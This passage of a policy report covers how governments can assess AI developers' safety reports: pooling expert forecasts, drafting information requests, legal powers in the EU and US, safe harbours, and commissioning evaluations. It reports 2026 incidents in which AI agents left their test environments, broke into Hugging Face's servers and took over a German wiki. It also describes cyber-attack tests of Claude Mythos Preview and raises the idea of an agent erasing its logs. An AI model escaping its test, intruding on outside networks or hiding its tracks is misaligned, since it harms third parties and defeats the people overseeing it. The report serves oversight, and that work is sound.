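The mean is appropriate when one expert is right, the others are wrong, and the office doesn't know which one is right. One very high estimate can raise it a lot. The geometric mean is appropriate when all five experts are imprecisely estimating the same quantity. It is sensitive to very low estimates, and a single zero makes the result zero, so the office should not accept zero as an answer. The median leaves out extreme answers, even if one comes from the only person who knows about the contractors.

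The office should choose its method before it sees the experts' estimates. It should also pass on all five estimates, because an official who hears only "about 6%" will not know that one of the five experts thinks an attack is nearly as likely as not.

### Which methods do better

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on questions with known answers. The anonymous rounds described above come from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with simple averages of individual first estimates. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that just talked, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of the subjects in these studies were students answering general knowledge questions, so the results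 are better evidence about the procedure than about experts.

The best evidence on how to pool experts' forecasts comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011. Ville Satopää and colleagues used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Their method, published in 2014, takes the geometric mean of the odds and then makes it more extreme. It beat several common alternatives, including the plain average. The adjustment is made because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, while the group knows more and can be more confident.

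An AI office should adopt the geometric mean with some caution and probably leave out the push toward more extreme values. For rare events, that push moves the estimate closer to zero. Raising odds of 0.0604 to the power of 1.5, for example, lowers the probability from 5.7% to 1.5%. That would be reasonable if five experts had each found separate evidence that an attack was unlikely. If all five have read the same summary from the developer, they have no extra knowledge to justify the lower estimate.

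Another method is to ask experts questions from their field to which the office already knows the answers, then give more weight to the experts who do better. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke examined 33 studies that used this method. In 26 of them, the weighted estimates did better than equally weighted ones on a combined measure of accuracy and precision. Good test questions take time to write, so the office would have to prepare them before a report arrives.

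Experts can be wrong about what AI will do in their own field. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts expected no model to do that before 2030, but further testing indicated that a model released in April 2025 already had. The experts may well have been right about the virology, but an office that asked them only for the overall risk would have received an estimate based on an outdated view of AI. It is safer to give the experts the test result and ask how it changes the risk.

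### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Governments faced a similar problem well before frontier AI. In 2011, two teams of scientists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. Both teams had US government funding, and both had submitted papers to leading journals.

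The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to read the papers before publication. In December 2011 the government announced the board's advice that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It said it would look for a way to give those details to researchers who needed them. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so they were already partly public.

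In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers and officials, who preferred full publication after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the essential content of Fouchier's. The government accepted both recommendations, and both papers had appeared by late June.

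Several things had changed in the meantime. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die, whereas many people had thought it was both airborne and deadly. The board had also heard a classified briefing about the risk of misuse, and arguments that knowing the mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. And nobody had found a workable way to share the details with only some researchers, partly because of export controls.

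It was reasonable for the board to change its advice when it had better information. But most of that information existed in December, and one telephone call to the authors could have settled whether the ferrets died. Experts who read a safety report should therefore say which missing facts would change their minds, so that the office can ask the developer for those first. The plan to share the details with selected researchers also depended on a system that didn't exist, and someone should have checked whether it did before recommending the plan.

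One member, Michael Osterholm, wrote afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers of the March meeting to produce its outcome. Whether or not he was right, any expert consultation is vulnerable to this because the government chooses whom the experts hear. In this case, the government had also paid for the research in question. An office can reduce the suspicion by letting the experts call their own witnesses. The EU panel has a similar arrangement, in which the chair may ask for a public hearing if three members want one.

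### Secrecy and speed

The best-qualified expert often has no security clearance. The office can sometimes avoid this problem by splitting the question, so that the expert learns nothing about the group under suspicion. It might ask an uncleared engineer how likely the attack on water plants is to work if a competent group tries it, and ask cleared analysts how likely it is that such a group will try in the next six months. If the engineer says 20% and the analysts say 10%, the probability of a successful attack is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The analysts need to hear the engineer's answer before giving theirs, because a group is more likely to try something that works.

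Some questions can't be split this way, for instance when the intelligence is about the same technique the model found. For these, Hersman favours a small core of people with clearances, plus one-time briefings for others. She also points to a proposal for a reserve corps of experts whom the government vets in advance and can call up as temporary employees. The reserve corps is probably the best value of these options, because most of the experts it needs would not leave their current jobs, and the government would pay them only when it called them up.

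Vetting experts in advance would also save time. The biosecurity board's first review took about two months, which was tolerable because the journals could wait, but a developer that plans to release a model in five weeks might not wait that long. For an urgent report, an office with a list of vetted experts could send out the question in the morning, collect private estimates by noon, circulate the reasons behind them in the afternoon and have revised estimates by evening. It should mark this first answer as low confidence and repeat the exercise when more evidence arrives.

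In the first day or two, a few experts who can be reached by phone are more useful than a panel of 60 that has to vote. The EU panel's procedures allow for small teams, and the AI Office can ask a few members for their views long before anyone proposes an alert.

### Experts who work for developers

Few people understand both virology and AI, and developers pay many of them to write and run tests. A government office that excludes everyone with such ties might lose the people who know the model best, but if it includes them, it may be asking them to assess a company that pays them.

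Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that someone could reasonably see as a problem, including those of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The ban covers members' own contracts during their two-year term, but it does not expressly mention contracts between a developer and a member's employer. It also sets no waiting period for people who leave a company to join the panel or who join a company afterwards. Employer contracts are a practical concern because Apollo Research, for example, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has to settle such cases when it assigns tasks, taking possible conflicts into account.

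The EU also keeps interest groups in a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which openly represents industry and civil society. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the forum's members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for the rest. Companies can thus make their case without sitting among the independent experts.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that outside experts could receive reports without the developer's name, mainly to protect its reputation. This would also make it harder for an expert to favour a client. They admit that readers may guess the company from the tests it ran. An expert who does not know whose model it is also cannot declare a conflict of interest, so the office, which does know, would have to check each expert's ties to the developer before sending the report.

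Experts' existing views on AI risk can bias their advice, as money can. In October, Bengio and around 400 other scientists signed an open letter calling for an international body to oversee the containment of advanced AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Neither view disqualifies an expert, but a group drawn entirely from one side could produce five estimates that agree closely and are all wrong. The office should therefore include people who disagree with each other.

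A sensible compromise for experts with financial ties is to let them explain what they know in the exchange of reasons but leave their estimates out of the pool. The office can also calculate the result with and without those estimates. Suppose the developer employs the two experts who answered 1% and 2% in the example. Excluding their estimates raises the geometric mean of the odds from 5.7% to 13.6%, which is above the 10% threshold for taking the precaution. The office would then have to ask what the two low estimates are based on, and have someone without ties to the developer check it.

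## Asking the developer for more information

Experts who assess a safety report soon have questions that only the developer can answer, such as what protected the simulated water plants that the model failed to take over. The government then sends an information request, which is a demand or an invitation to supply documents, data or answers. A badly drafted request can produce thousands of useless pages, and even a good one may fail if an honest answer would harm the company too much.

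### What a good request contains

The drafter should first identify the decision that the answers will inform. Suppose the agency must decide whether to warn plant owners before the developer releases its model. It needs to know which equipment the model attacked and why the attacks failed at three of the ten simulated plants. It does not need the training data, and asking for it would give the company's lawyers something to contest. If the request states the decision at the top, an engineer at the company can also volunteer relevant facts the drafter didn't know to ask for.

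Each question should have an answer that later evidence could show to be true or false. "Has the activity stopped?" can easily lead to an honest mistake, like the one OpenAI's staff made in July. The government should instead ask the company to list every copy of the model, say who checked each one and when, and name the systems that nobody has checked yet. Staff will guess if they have to give a definite answer, so the form should also accept "we do not know", with a date by which the company expects to know.

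The agency can set the deadline for the developer's answers by counting back from the release date. The water-plant model is due for release in 35 days. If owners need 14 days to protect their plants, outside evaluators need 7 to repeat the test, and the agency needs 5 to decide and write the warning, the answers must arrive within 35 − 14 − 7 − 5 = 9 days. A habitual one-month deadline would leave only five days for these steps. The company can send logs and test scores in the first two days, because it already has them, and its analysis by the ninth.

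The request should list the records to keep: the exact model version, its instructions and transcripts, network logs, and staff messages about earlier alerts. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but forgetting to turn off automatic deletion usually is not. Both sides also need a named contact, and the company's should have the authority to make an engineer look something up at night.

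Incidents are often harder to count than to describe. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in and identified three incidents. The accuracy of that count depends on the search. A government can ask the company to search twice by different methods, for instance once for connections to outside addresses and once for phrases in the transcripts that suggest an incident, and to report how many incidents both searches found.

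Suppose the first search finds 8 incidents, the second finds 6, and 4 appear in both. The company then knows of 8 + 6 − 4 = 10. The second search caught 4 of the first one's 8, so it seems to catch about half of all incidents, and since it found 6, there are probably about 12. If *a* and *b* are the numbers that the two searches found and *m* is the overlap, the estimate is

N = a × b ÷ m = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12.

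Both searches probably missed two incidents. This estimate uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. It assumes that an incident missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. If an agent erased its logs, both searches would miss the incident, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

### Questions for a cyber report and a biology report

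Most of the cybersecurity and biology items that Kolt and colleagues list are easy to turn into questions. The first set below is for a developer whose agent left a test and entered another company's network. The last question is not on their list, but the incidents of 2026 show that it is needed.

| Question on the cyber incident | What the answer is for |
|---|---|
| Which software and hardware made up the test environment, and which flaws in them did you already know about? | Warning other developers that use the same products |
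| For each known flaw, what did you do about it, or why did you keep using the product? | Telling bad luck from a risk the company accepted |
| Which cloud providers and data centres ran the model? | Finding others who hold logs or can shut the model down |
| Did anyone, or any agent, reach the model's weights or the training systems? | Learning whether a copy may exist outside the company |
| Has the model found new flaws, written malware, tricked people or copied itself in any test? Give results with safeguards on and off. | Judging how much further it could have gone |
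| Which accounts and passwords could the agent use, and when did you cancel each? | Confirming that the access has ended |
| Which outside systems did it reach or try to reach, and in which countries? | Deciding whom to notify |

The second set is for a developer that reports that its model gave testers substantial help with planning work on a dangerous pathogen.

| Question on the biology finding | What the answer is for |
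|---|---|
| How many people took the test, what laboratory experience did they have, and who chose the tasks? | Judging how far the result applies to other users |
| How well did a similar group do with textbooks and a search engine? | Measuring what the model adds |
| At which stages did the model help, from general background to laboratory work? Answer with scores, not with the model's text. | Choosing the right expert |
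| Did you retrain the model or connect it to biology software for the test, and could a customer do the same? | Learning whether the public version has the ability |
| Which biology papers and laboratory protocols did you put into the training data or leave out? | Seeing whether the company could reduce the ability |
| Who has used the ability so far, and how often did users break your rules? | Looking for misuse |
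| What identity checks must a user pass to get access? | Deciding whether restricted access is a realistic safeguard |

An answer to the third question could help someone who wants a weapon, so a vetted biologist should read the transcripts at the company's office, and nobody should email them. Kolt and colleagues say that only government should receive information about training data and deployment plans, so if the answers to a request will also go to outside experts, questions on those two topics should go in a separate annex.

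Fourteen questions would be too many for the first hours of an incident. An official who can ask only two should probably ask which outside systems the agent reached and whether its access has ended.

### Which powers compel an answer

| Power | Who uses it | Must the developer answer? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 of the EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, or risk a fine | Must serve to assess compliance with the Act |
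| Special order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes; courts enforce it | Designed for studies of an industry, which take months |
| Civil investigative demand | FTC | Yes; courts enforce it | Must concern possible unfair or deceptive conduct, or another matter within the FTC's remit |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee of either chamber | Yes, or risk contempt | Enforcement is slow, and the committee may publish the answers |
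| Grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors | Yes, or risk contempt | Criminal cases only; secrecy rules restrict sharing with technical agencies |
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The President and agencies he chooses | Yes, or risk a fine or prison | Must serve the Act's purposes; Congress has to keep renewing it |
| State subpoena | A state attorney general | Yes; state courts enforce it | Must concern a possible breach of state law |
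| Voluntary request | Anyone, including CAISI and UK AISI | No | The company can decline or answer in part |

In the United States, a company may decline a federal agency's voluntary request for information. But if it answers with a material lie, it commits a crime, and the person responsible can face up to five years in prison.

The FTC has used both of its powers on AI companies. It sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand in 2023, and in January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships. Its staff published the resulting report a year later, which is acceptable for a study but too slow for an incident. An agency that asks the same questions of ten or more companies normally needs clearance from the White House budget office, so the FTC tends to send these orders to nine or fewer.

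The 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs and test results was based on the Defense Production Act. The order was revoked, but another president could use section 705 of the Act again while it is in force. The government would first have to define what it needs and check that no other agency already has adequate data. Section 705 protects the confidentiality of the answers better than a congressional subpoena does. But the Act exists to maintain the supply of goods for national defence, and a developer could argue in court that a safety test has little to do with that.

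When a report is urgent, the agency should telephone the company and send a voluntary request the same day, while the agency's lawyers prepare a compulsory one. The company may answer a precise question within an hour, even if it would fight a subpoena for weeks.

### Whether the first EU requests were binding

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office made its first requests on August 24, 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers, so this is probably first-hand. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. The company must reply only if the Commission issues the request by formal decision. Despite that title, Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding.

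The law supports Mondaq. The European Commission's *Article 91* provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring an Article 91 request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Mondaq places the split between simple requests and decisions in Article 75, which concerns certain AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. If the August letters rested on Article 91, as their subject and recipients suggest, the companies had to answer them, whatever the letters were titled.

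The word "simple" may describe how the AI Office intends to enforce its requests for information. Under Article 91, each request must include a warning about fines for false answers but doesn't have to include one about failing to answer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and a company that ignores both faces a fine.

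Mondaq's date for the requests, August 29, is probably wrong, because Euractiv reported them on August 26. August 29 was a Saturday, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the practical rules for these requests. The Commission can send them before it opens proceedings against a company, and can extend a deadline if the company gives good reasons before it passes. Each request restarts the five-year period in which the Commission may impose a fine, up to a total of ten years. A document that contains malware counts as never received. This protects the Commission's computers but makes it hard for a company to submit attack code that an agent wrote, so the AI Office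 should arrange a safe way to receive such files before it asks for them.

### The EU's questions from August to December

The AI Office prefers to begin with voluntary talks, called technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough.

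The August requests covered safety practices and copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside security advice, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing their replies in October. The safety questions were general, and Virkkunen's description of them includes no request for an account of a particular incident.

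In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October 14 Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the summer's break-ins. According to that report, the AI Office sent them because it had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen's list closely matches the August questions, so the October coverage may have mixed up two rounds of requests. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission contacted both companies in October about the breaches and asked whether any EU organization was affected.

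The best-documented questions about the incidents are those of November 6, because Virkkunen described them herself to ECO and other reporters. She said the AI Office had asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the AI Office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

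KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company had received two requests and that their replies arrived on November 24. It is the only source for either detail. If it is right, the companies answered the November questions within 18 days.

The number of incidents is one of the first things an official would want to know, but the AI Office apparently did not formally ask for it until November. It may have asked privately in the summer, since the Commission's spokesperson said it was in close contact with the companies.

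On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) had prematurely described the October requests as an investigation.

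The AI Office can already question companies without opening formal proceedings. Opening them would be a step towards a fine and would give the companies rights of defence. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can see the documents the Commission relies on.

### Whether the AI Act covers models still in testing

The break-ins happened during tests, and at least one of the models was internal and unavailable to customers. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes a recital, one of the explanatory clauses at the front of the Act, which says the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release "for the sole purpose of research,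 development and prototyping activities". On this reading, a developer has no duties under the Act for an unreleased model. For this reason, legal specialists cited by Hardwareluxx think the Act does not apply to the incidents.

A Commission official disagreed, according to the same article, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test and affects the EU market. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Act offers some support for this. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Companies must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk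 during internal research.

The Commission could also argue that the exclusion for testing does not apply, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions and the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The Act's definition weakens this argument, because it describes such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to enter another company's network.

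Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on which models were involved. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol alongside its internal research model. The exclusion covers work done before a model goes on the market, so it would be hard to apply to a model that European customers could already use. The company could reply that the version with its safeguards switched off was a different model that was never for sale. The AI Office should therefore ask when each model became available in the EU and how the tested version differed from the released one, including every difference.

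The Commission seems to have the stronger case when a released model was involved, and the companies seem to have the stronger case when only an unreleased model was. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's courts may have to decide whether the Act applies. Until then, a company that refuses to answer because it believes the Act does not apply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it is wrong.

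### Inquiries in the United States

On September 30, an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the break-in cannot have prompted it. The FTC can ask whether a company's public statements about safety were true, which is a narrower question than whether its models are dangerous. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a company that answers the Force's questions has to assume the FTC may follow up.

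In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the same break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Answering a senator's letter is voluntary. Only a committee can issue a subpoena, and when control of the Senate changes in January, Hawley would need the new majority's support to get one. An inquiry can still be useful without a subpoena, because a hearing puts the answers on the public record, where other governments can read them.

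Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating too. California has the most specific law, SB 53. It does not clearly give the Office of Emergency Services the power to compel answers, but the attorney general enforces the act and can issue subpoenas in an investigation. SB 53 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. California could therefore investigate what a company said about an incident even if the company was not required to report the incident itself.

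A developer that gets questions from the EU, the FTC, a senator and a state at the same time will probably send them all the same cautious answer from its lawyers. Agencies could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common set of factual questions and asking their legal questions separately.

### Why a developer might hold back

A developer's honest answer can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Bot Mutiny's list of OpenAI's agent incidents already includes a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face. Most federal appeals courts in the United States hold that a company that gives a confidential legal analysis to a government agency can no longer withhold it from private opponents in a lawsuit. Officials should ask for logs, dates and other facts, which were never privileged, and not for the lawyers' analysis.

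Fear of lawsuits also affects what a company allows its investigators to write down. In 2020, a court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on its data breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others who deal with data breaches, and found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. For the same reason, an AI developer may have no written root-cause analysis to give a government that asks for one.

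Leaks are also a risk. Bloomberg's sources on the EU proceedings asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. The Commission's rules protect business secrets, but under them anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the company under investigation may get access to them. Unredacted versions go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. Giving the company access seems fair, but an independent evaluator who depends on developers for work might hesitate to volunteer anything.

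Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, which makes it harder to avoid embarrassing results by not testing. Developers can still choose easy tests, so the biology questions include one about who chose the tasks.

### Safe harbours in aviation and cybersecurity

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

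The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting system, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for pilots who report within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and did not involve a crime or an accident. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Pilots had little reason to report before the waiver existed, though this does not prove that the waiver causes the reporting.

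The same arrangement would suit AI near misses, with reports going to a body such as CAISI that can't punish anyone. The Hugging Face break-in would not qualify, because it did actual harm and was possibly a crime.

The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which are a closer match to AI developers. An airline escapes a fine if it discloses a violation before the FAA finds it, the violation was inadvertent, and the airline stops it at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It kept flying some of them for another eight days, and an FAA supervisor let it. When inspectors made this public in 2008, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. An AI safe harbour needs the same requirement to stop at once, with someone outside the company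 to check that the activity has stopped.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is another useful model. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report under the Act, and courts may not admit the report as evidence, but people harmed by the incident can still sue over the incident itself. A company that fails to report may receive a subpoena from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which can pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. This design rewards companies for reporting without taking away victims' right to sue, and it is probably the best one for AI.

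Companies may not share information even when the law protects them for doing so. A 2015 law shields companies that pass signs of cyberattacks to the government, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the volume shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

The AI Act has no safe harbour from fines, but the EU's Code of Practice makes filing a report less risky. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a clause under which reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a case in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages. Nobody was hurt, and Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition of a serious incident. The clause may have made it easier for OpenAI to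 file anyway, but the company's disclosures were already under scrutiny, which gave it other reasons to report.

Anonymous reports do little to hide which company wrote them when there are so few developers. If ten companies file reports and one detail rules out seven of them, a reader has a one-in-three chance of guessing the source. Kolt and colleagues sensibly want governments to receive the version that names the developer in any case.

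### Penalties for false answers

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Suppose admitting an incident would cost this company €100 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it has a 10% chance of being caught in a lie, the expected fine is at most 0.1 × €600 million = €60 million, so a company that cared only about money would lie. The fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%. Since the law fixes the maximum fine, the AI Office has to raise the chance of detection.

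The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with model developers, and a channel for companies that build products on the models. Kolt and colleagues suggest using auditors approved by the regulator. The easiest check is to compare the developer's answer with the victim's logs, since a developer cannot edit records that another company holds.

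Kolt and colleagues propose something like a bond for a voluntary system. Each developer pays a sum when it joins and gets it back in instalments for as long as it takes part in good faith. This punishes a dishonest member without a court case, but someone has to judge good faith, and the sum would have to be very large to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

Individuals respond to penalties differently from companies because only individuals can go to prison. In November 2016, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified to the FTC about an earlier data breach. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on millions of users. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, and it did not tell the FTC until a new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction in 2022. The law against lying to investigators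 had not prevented the concealment, but the verdict gave security chiefs a personal reason to check the answers they sign for the government.

Strict penalties can also slow honest answers. The Commission can fine a company for a reply that is incorrect or incomplete only through negligence, so the safest course for a cautious lawyer is to wait until the investigation is complete. OpenAI gave almost the same reason for its four-week silence over Medicare. The AI Office could avoid this by labelling the first deadline as provisional and promising not to fine a company for an early estimate that it corrects promptly. The promise should not cover a company that knew its estimate was wrong when it sent it.

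## Asking for more evaluations

A developer can answer every question honestly and still not know what its model can do. Someone has to run the model to learn whether one that took control of seven simulated water plants would take control of nine with better tools, or whether an agent that left its test environment once would do so again, because no document shows this. An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards.

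Before asking for another evaluation, the agency should write down which results would change its decision. If it would warn plant owners at either a 20% or a 70% success rate, it should not spend a week measuring the rate more precisely. If the warning depends on whether the attack works on plants that keep their control systems off the internet, the agency should request a test of that. It can stop testing once no remaining test could change its response.

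### Who should run the test

The agency can ask the developer, a government institute such as CAISI or UK AISI, or an evaluator independent of both to run the test.

| | Developer | Government institute | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can start the same day, since it already runs the model | Days with an agreement in place, longer without one | Days to start; four weeks to a public report in the Hugging Face case |
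| Access | Everything | What an agreement or a law provides | What the developer grants |
| Expertise | Knows the model best, but may lack specialists in the threatened field | Has its own test networks and can consult intelligence agencies | Strong on how models behave; usually has no secret information |
| Conflict of interest | Gains from a reassuring result | Needs the developer's goodwill where access is voluntary; answers to politicians | Needs developers to invite it back |
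| Legal basis | Needs none; the EU requires tests of the most capable models | Agreements in the US and UK; Article 92 of the AI Act in the EU | A contract with the developer, or an appointment by a government |

For a newly reported capability, the developer should usually run the first additional tests, because it may need only an afternoon to rerun a test with one condition changed. The agency can reduce the developer's conflict of interest by supplying the tasks itself and having an outsider watch. A government institute should then repeat any test whose result would justify an expensive response. The institute is also the best choice when a test requires secret knowledge, such as what a foreign weapons programme can already do.

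After an incident, the public may want an account from someone other than the developer that caused it. An independent evaluator is more credible, but only if the developer does not decide what the evaluator sees.

### What access a useful test needs

The tester needs a version of the model without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and a version with them to measure how well the safeguards hold. If the model completes an attack in several attempts without its filters but in none with them, the filters are protecting the public, and the tester should next try to get around them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that some developers sometimes give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards.

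The tester also needs complete logs, including the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A model can score zero because it lacked the ability, refused the task, or lost its connection halfway through, and the tester can only tell which from the log.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, shows what someone could turn it into after stealing its weights or getting the developer's permission to retrain it. It can also reveal an ability that the model has but does not use when asked. Developers are likely to resist this request more than the others, because fine-tuning takes longer and exposes more of how their product works.

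Finally, the tester needs enough computing power. Developers cap how many tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a user can process each minute. When investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first gave them 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million, then 400 million, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The company's own cyber filters also hindered the analysis until OpenAI switched them off. An agency should address token limits and filters in its request, or the tester may spend the first days resolving them.

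### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that month. The main test was to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which requires 32 steps and which UK AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

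The network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody defended it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A conclusion like this can help an agency decide which organizations to warn first.

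The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself. A tester checking the water-plant report could avoid this problem by starting some attempts beyond the office network.

A result also applies only to the version tested. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An agency relying on the April failure would have had outdated information by mid-May.

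### What ten attempts can show

The April result of three successes in ten suggests a success rate of 30%, but a model with a rather different rate could easily produce the same result. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, the range of rates compatible with the result, which here runs from about 7% to about 65%. At the lower end, three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

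That sounds too vague to act on, but it may not be. An attacker can try more than once. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − p)⁵.

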